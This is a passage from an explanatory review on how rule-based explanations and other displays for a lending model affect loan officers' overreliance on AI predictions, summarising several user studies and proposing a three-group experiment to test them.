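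We would therefore expect a rule to increase trust when its conditions match what the user already believes and the user can't easily check the prediction. It should reduce trust when the user has clear expectations about which facts matter and the rule uses others, especially ones the user finds unacceptable, such as race. It should make little difference when the user already has a firm opinion, as many people judging Eurovision songs seem to have had.

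Lower trust is not always an improvement, because a model may be right for reasons that look odd to people. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* notes that its best classifier relied on statistical rather than causal relations, which may not match the human-like reasoning users expect. Distrust of odd rules would not help the applicant with 640 either, because the rule for her rejection is the same plausible one the officer sees for applicants who really will default.

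## Presenting rules so that users notice wrong predictions

A lender can help a loan officer notice wrong rejections by changing what appears beside the rule or what she does before accepting a prediction. A good change would lead her to accept fewer wrong rejections while still accepting the correct ones.

### Clearer wording

"The model predicts a bad loan for 97% of such applicants" is harder to misread than "precision: 97%", and counts may be clearer still. Kliegr and colleagues recommend counts for rules because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors of judgement with frequencies than with percentages. For the invented lending model, the display could read:

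*Of 4,000 past applicants, 1,000 had a credit score of 649 or lower. The model predicted a bad loan for 970 of these 1,000.*

This gives the rule's coverage and precision without using either word. It also guards against confusion of the inverse, in which people swap the condition and the conclusion. For example, an officer might wrongly think that 97% of rejected applicants have low scores. If the model rejects 2,000 of the 4,000 applicants, the true share is 970 out of 2,000, or less than half. For rules with several conditions, Kliegr and colleagues suggest wording such as "and also", which is harder to misread than "and".

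Better wording can correct a misunderstanding, but the same two sentences appear with every rejection under the rule, whether the rejection is right or wrong. Officers who mistook the 97% for the chance of default will therefore probably accept fewer rejections of both kinds, and the other officers' decisions probably will not change. The advice on wording comes from research on how people judge probabilities, not from experiments with anchors, and Kliegr and colleagues warn that such remedies need further validation.

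### Showing how often the model was right

A lender could add the line "Among such applicants, the model was right in 61% of cases." To compute this accuracy within the rule, the lender needs applicants with known outcomes whom it did not use to train the model or to find the rule. Strictly speaking, an officer reviewing a rejection needs a slightly different number, the share of the 970 rejected applicants who default, which is 62% (600 applicants).

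*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) used wording that covers both precision and correctness, although it describes an AI's confidence rather than a rule. People read that out of 100 similar cases, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. For a lending rule, the wording would be "Out of 100 applicants like this, the model would predict a bad loan for 97, and 60 of those 97 would default."

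The officer can use the 61% to judge which rules to doubt, but not which rejections under a rule are wrong, because the figure is the same for everyone the rule covers. Suppose she handles 100 rejections under this rule and 100 under another where the model is right 95% of the time, and she can't tell right from wrong rejections within either rule. Without the extra line, she accepts 80% of the rejections under each rule. With it, she accepts half of those under the first and 95% of those under the second.

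| Out of 200 rejections | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Right rejections accepted (of 156) | 125 | 121 |
| Wrong rejections accepted (of 44) | 35 | 24 |
| Correct decisions in all | 134 | 140 |

Overreliance falls from 80% to 55%, and she overrules few correct rejections. However, she would get 156 decisions right by accepting every prediction, because even under the first rule a rejection is more likely to be right than wrong. The 61% is a reason to check the applicant's file before deciding whether to overrule the model.

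For narrow rules, the lender may have too few cases to compute a useful number. If the model was right about a share *s* of *n* covered cases, a common 95% interval for its true accuracy (the Wilson interval) is

( *s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

If the model is right in 610 of 1,000 cases, the interval runs from 58% to 64%. If it is right in 12 of 20, the interval runs from 39% to 78%, so the model could be worse than a coin toss or fairly good. Getting the interval down to about five points either way takes roughly 370 cases that the rule covers. For a rule that covers 1.1% of cases, like the average anchor for the neural network that predicted rearrest, the lender would need about 34,000 cases with known outcomes. Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing an interval of this kind, but even "right in 12 of 20 cases" would show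 users how few cases the figure is based on.

In the closest test of this idea, which did not use rules, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people how an AI behaved on particular groups of cases, including groups where it often failed (*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*). The descriptions improved people's decisions overall but did not reliably lead them to correct the AI's failures. In a task with reviews, accuracy on the described groups did not change significantly. Part of the improvement came from cases without a description, where people relied on the AI more often. An officer who sees warnings on some rules may likewise become less careful with rules that have none.

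### Confidence, exceptions and the other outcome

The model's confidence can differ between two applicants covered by the same rule, so it could in principle help an officer tell right rejections from wrong ones. To do so, it has to be calibrated, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Calibration can change the number a good deal, as in an example from *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* where it lowers the displayed confidence from 82 to 72.

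The evidence so far on showing confidence is not encouraging. In the loan experiment with real anchors, people agreed more with confident predictions even though these were no more accurate in the cases tested. Everyone who saw an anchor also saw the confidence, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested that effect in an experiment on choosing ingredients for meals. People who saw the AI's suggestions with an explanation did not differ significantly from people who also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain.

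A display could also show cases that break the rule, such as the 30 applicants with low scores whom the model accepted. The model can be right about an exception to the rule, though it is wrong about most of these, since 20 of the 30 default. The exceptions show the officer how the model behaves, but they hardly help her decide when to overrule it. The 370 rejected applicants who repay would be more useful to her. Kaufman's study of the biased loan model showed cases that broke the rule to everyone who saw anchors, so it did not test the effect of showing them.

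The display could also show a rule for the opposite outcome. No anchor for "good loan" can cover the applicant with a score of 640, but the display could show the nearest one, whose score range she misses by a few points. The officer would then see what the model would have accepted, but not whether the applicant would repay. The insulin experiment tested hand-made contrastive rules, and people followed more of the advice when shown them.

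*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even designs that make people think first explain only the machine's decision and don't help them assess the other options. Evidence that the applicant will repay would help the officer consider the other option. An example is "Of 200 past applicants with low scores but no missed payments, 150 repaid," which is a rule about applicants rather than the model. Kliegr and colleagues similarly suggest showing conflicting rules to counter overconfidence. Both suggestions are based on argument rather than experimental results.

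### Past cases with known outcomes

The past cases shown to users can also differ between applicants who fall under the same rule. The results of two experiments seem to conflict on whether showing past cases reduces overreliance, and neither experiment combined them with rules.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while they made decisions. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI's predictions, six of which were wrong. They also saw LIME weights for eight of the cases and, for the other eight, the two most similar training cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

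| Correct decisions | No AI | AI with feature weights | AI with two past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI alone was right in 62.5% of these cases, so people shown past cases did better than either the AI or people working alone. When the AI was wrong, people shown feature weights did worse than they had alone, though the difference was clearly significant only for professions. People shown past cases did about as well as they had alone. Past cases therefore led to less overreliance than feature weights. The study had no group that saw only the predictions, so it can't show whether past cases reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation.

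Counts published by Chen and colleagues suggest that past cases helped people notice a wrong prediction when the AI had also been wrong about those cases, but may have misled them otherwise. In 23 decisions about wrong predictions, the AI had also been wrong about both past cases. People answered 15 of these correctly on their own and 20 with the past cases in view. In the other 55 decisions about wrong predictions, the AI had been right about at least one past case, and people answered 23 correctly on their own but only 14 with the past cases. These are few decisions, and Chen and colleagues treat their statistics as exploratory.

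Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people identify birds in 12 photographs. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs. Some people saw no explanation, while others saw the important parts of the photograph highlighted by SHAP, two similar photographs from the training data, or both.

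| Explanation | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The two groups with similar photographs, combined, gave up right answers significantly more often than the group without an explanation. If the rates in the table are treated as acceptance rates, d-prime is roughly 0.99 without an explanation and 0.79 with similar photographs. The photographs made people more willing to accept the AI's suggestions, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

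The most important difference is probably the labels. Casolin and colleagues left out the AI's predictions and the true species so that the photographs would contain no more information than the highlighting. In ten of the 12 cases, both photographs showed the species that the AI had suggested. Viewers could see that this species resembled the bird, but not that the AI had been wrong about similar birds. The comparisons also differed, since one study compared past cases with feature weights and the other found its clearest effect relative to no explanation. Thinking aloud may also have made the 26 people in the earlier study more attentive.

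Other results fit this account. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin, who found no benefit from examples, chose only examples that their model classified correctly. In the insulin experiment, the examples never showed the system's advice failing, and people followed the advice much more often.

A lender that shows past applicants next to a rule should therefore pick those most similar to the new applicant, whatever their outcome, and show what the model predicted for them and whether they repaid. If the officer sees that the model rejected four people with low scores and short credit histories, and that three of them repaid, she has a reason to doubt this rejection, whereas she would have a reason to accept it if most of them had defaulted.

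### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them. One group decided first and could then revise their answer, a second had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 people in the analysis had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. It explained its suggestions with estimates of carbohydrates and flavour, not rules.

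When the AI was wrong, people removed the ingredient it had picked 64% of the time if they saw everything at once, and 48% of the time with a forcing function (p = .003). For the complete decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. People without any AI did best on these meals, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing function.

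Over all meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with a forcing function (57%) and without one (56%). They did better with one when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right, and the averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the result is not specific to deciding first.

Loan officers who decide first may also stick with their own wrong decisions. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with a correct AI usually did not switch to its answer. If the model is accurate, more caution of this kind could do more harm than good.

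Recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, had people judge news items before and after seeing an AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, their final answers agreed with it about 61% of the time, both with SHAP highlighting and without any explanation, though this includes people who had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. When the highlighting was revealed step by step, with an extra cue to discourage overreliance, people agreed less often with wrong advice and possibly also less often with right advice, but the statistical evidence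 for these differences was weak.

### Making predictions easier to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against how bad a mistake would be. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, where an AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

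In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided took the most effort. In a second experiment, written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, presumably because they were hard to follow. The researchers then made mistakes obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Overreliance also fell when people could earn 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent.

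A lender can put facts that would raise doubts next to the rule, for example "No missed payments. First account opened 14 months ago." The officer would then see at once that the score of 640 comes from a short credit history. An applicant with the same score and six missed payments would get the same rule but different facts beside it. Neither an anchor nor any other display can mark the mistake in a loan prediction the way the blue path did in the maze. But if these facts predict repayment, officers should accept fewer wrong rejections and at least as many correct ones. This expectation is based on the maze results and still needs to be tested with rules.

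### A minimal test of a rule display

A first experiment could test the rule itself and the line about accuracy within it. It would need three groups, all of whom see the same application and can open the applicant's credit history with a click:

| Group | What people see besides the application |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | The model's prediction |
| Usual rule | The prediction, a real anchor and its precision |
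| Rule with accuracy | The same, plus how often the model was right under the rule and in how many cases |

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of an ordinary anchor, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the extra line. If the researchers tested several additions at once, they could not tell which had worked.

Each person would judge 40 past applications, 20 under rules for which the model was right in about 60% of cases and 20 under rules for which it was right in about 90%. With 8 wrong predictions in the first group and 2 in the second, a quarter of all predictions would be wrong, and the displayed accuracies would match the cases people see. The researchers should draw different applications for each person from a large pool, so that the result does not depend on a few unusual applicants. People should get no feedback after each case, as in real lending.

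Participants would first judge all 40 applications without the model, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, then judge them again with its predictions some days later, in a different order. This would show which decisions the model changed without making people commit to an answer immediately before they see its prediction.

The main outcome would be the share of wrong predictions that people accept, reported with the share of right predictions they accept. The researchers can compute d-prime and response bias from these two rates. They should also report correct decisions, how often people open the credit history, and stated trust at the end.

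If people's underlying rates of accepting wrong predictions have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each person sees only 10 wrong predictions, chance raises the observed standard deviation to about 25 points. The experiment would then need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in each of the two comparisons, with the usual 5% false-positive rate split between them.

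If the extra line works, then under the weaker rules people should open the credit history more often and accept fewer wrong predictions, while still accepting nearly as many right ones. If they accept fewer of both and d-prime stays the same, the line has only made them more cautious.
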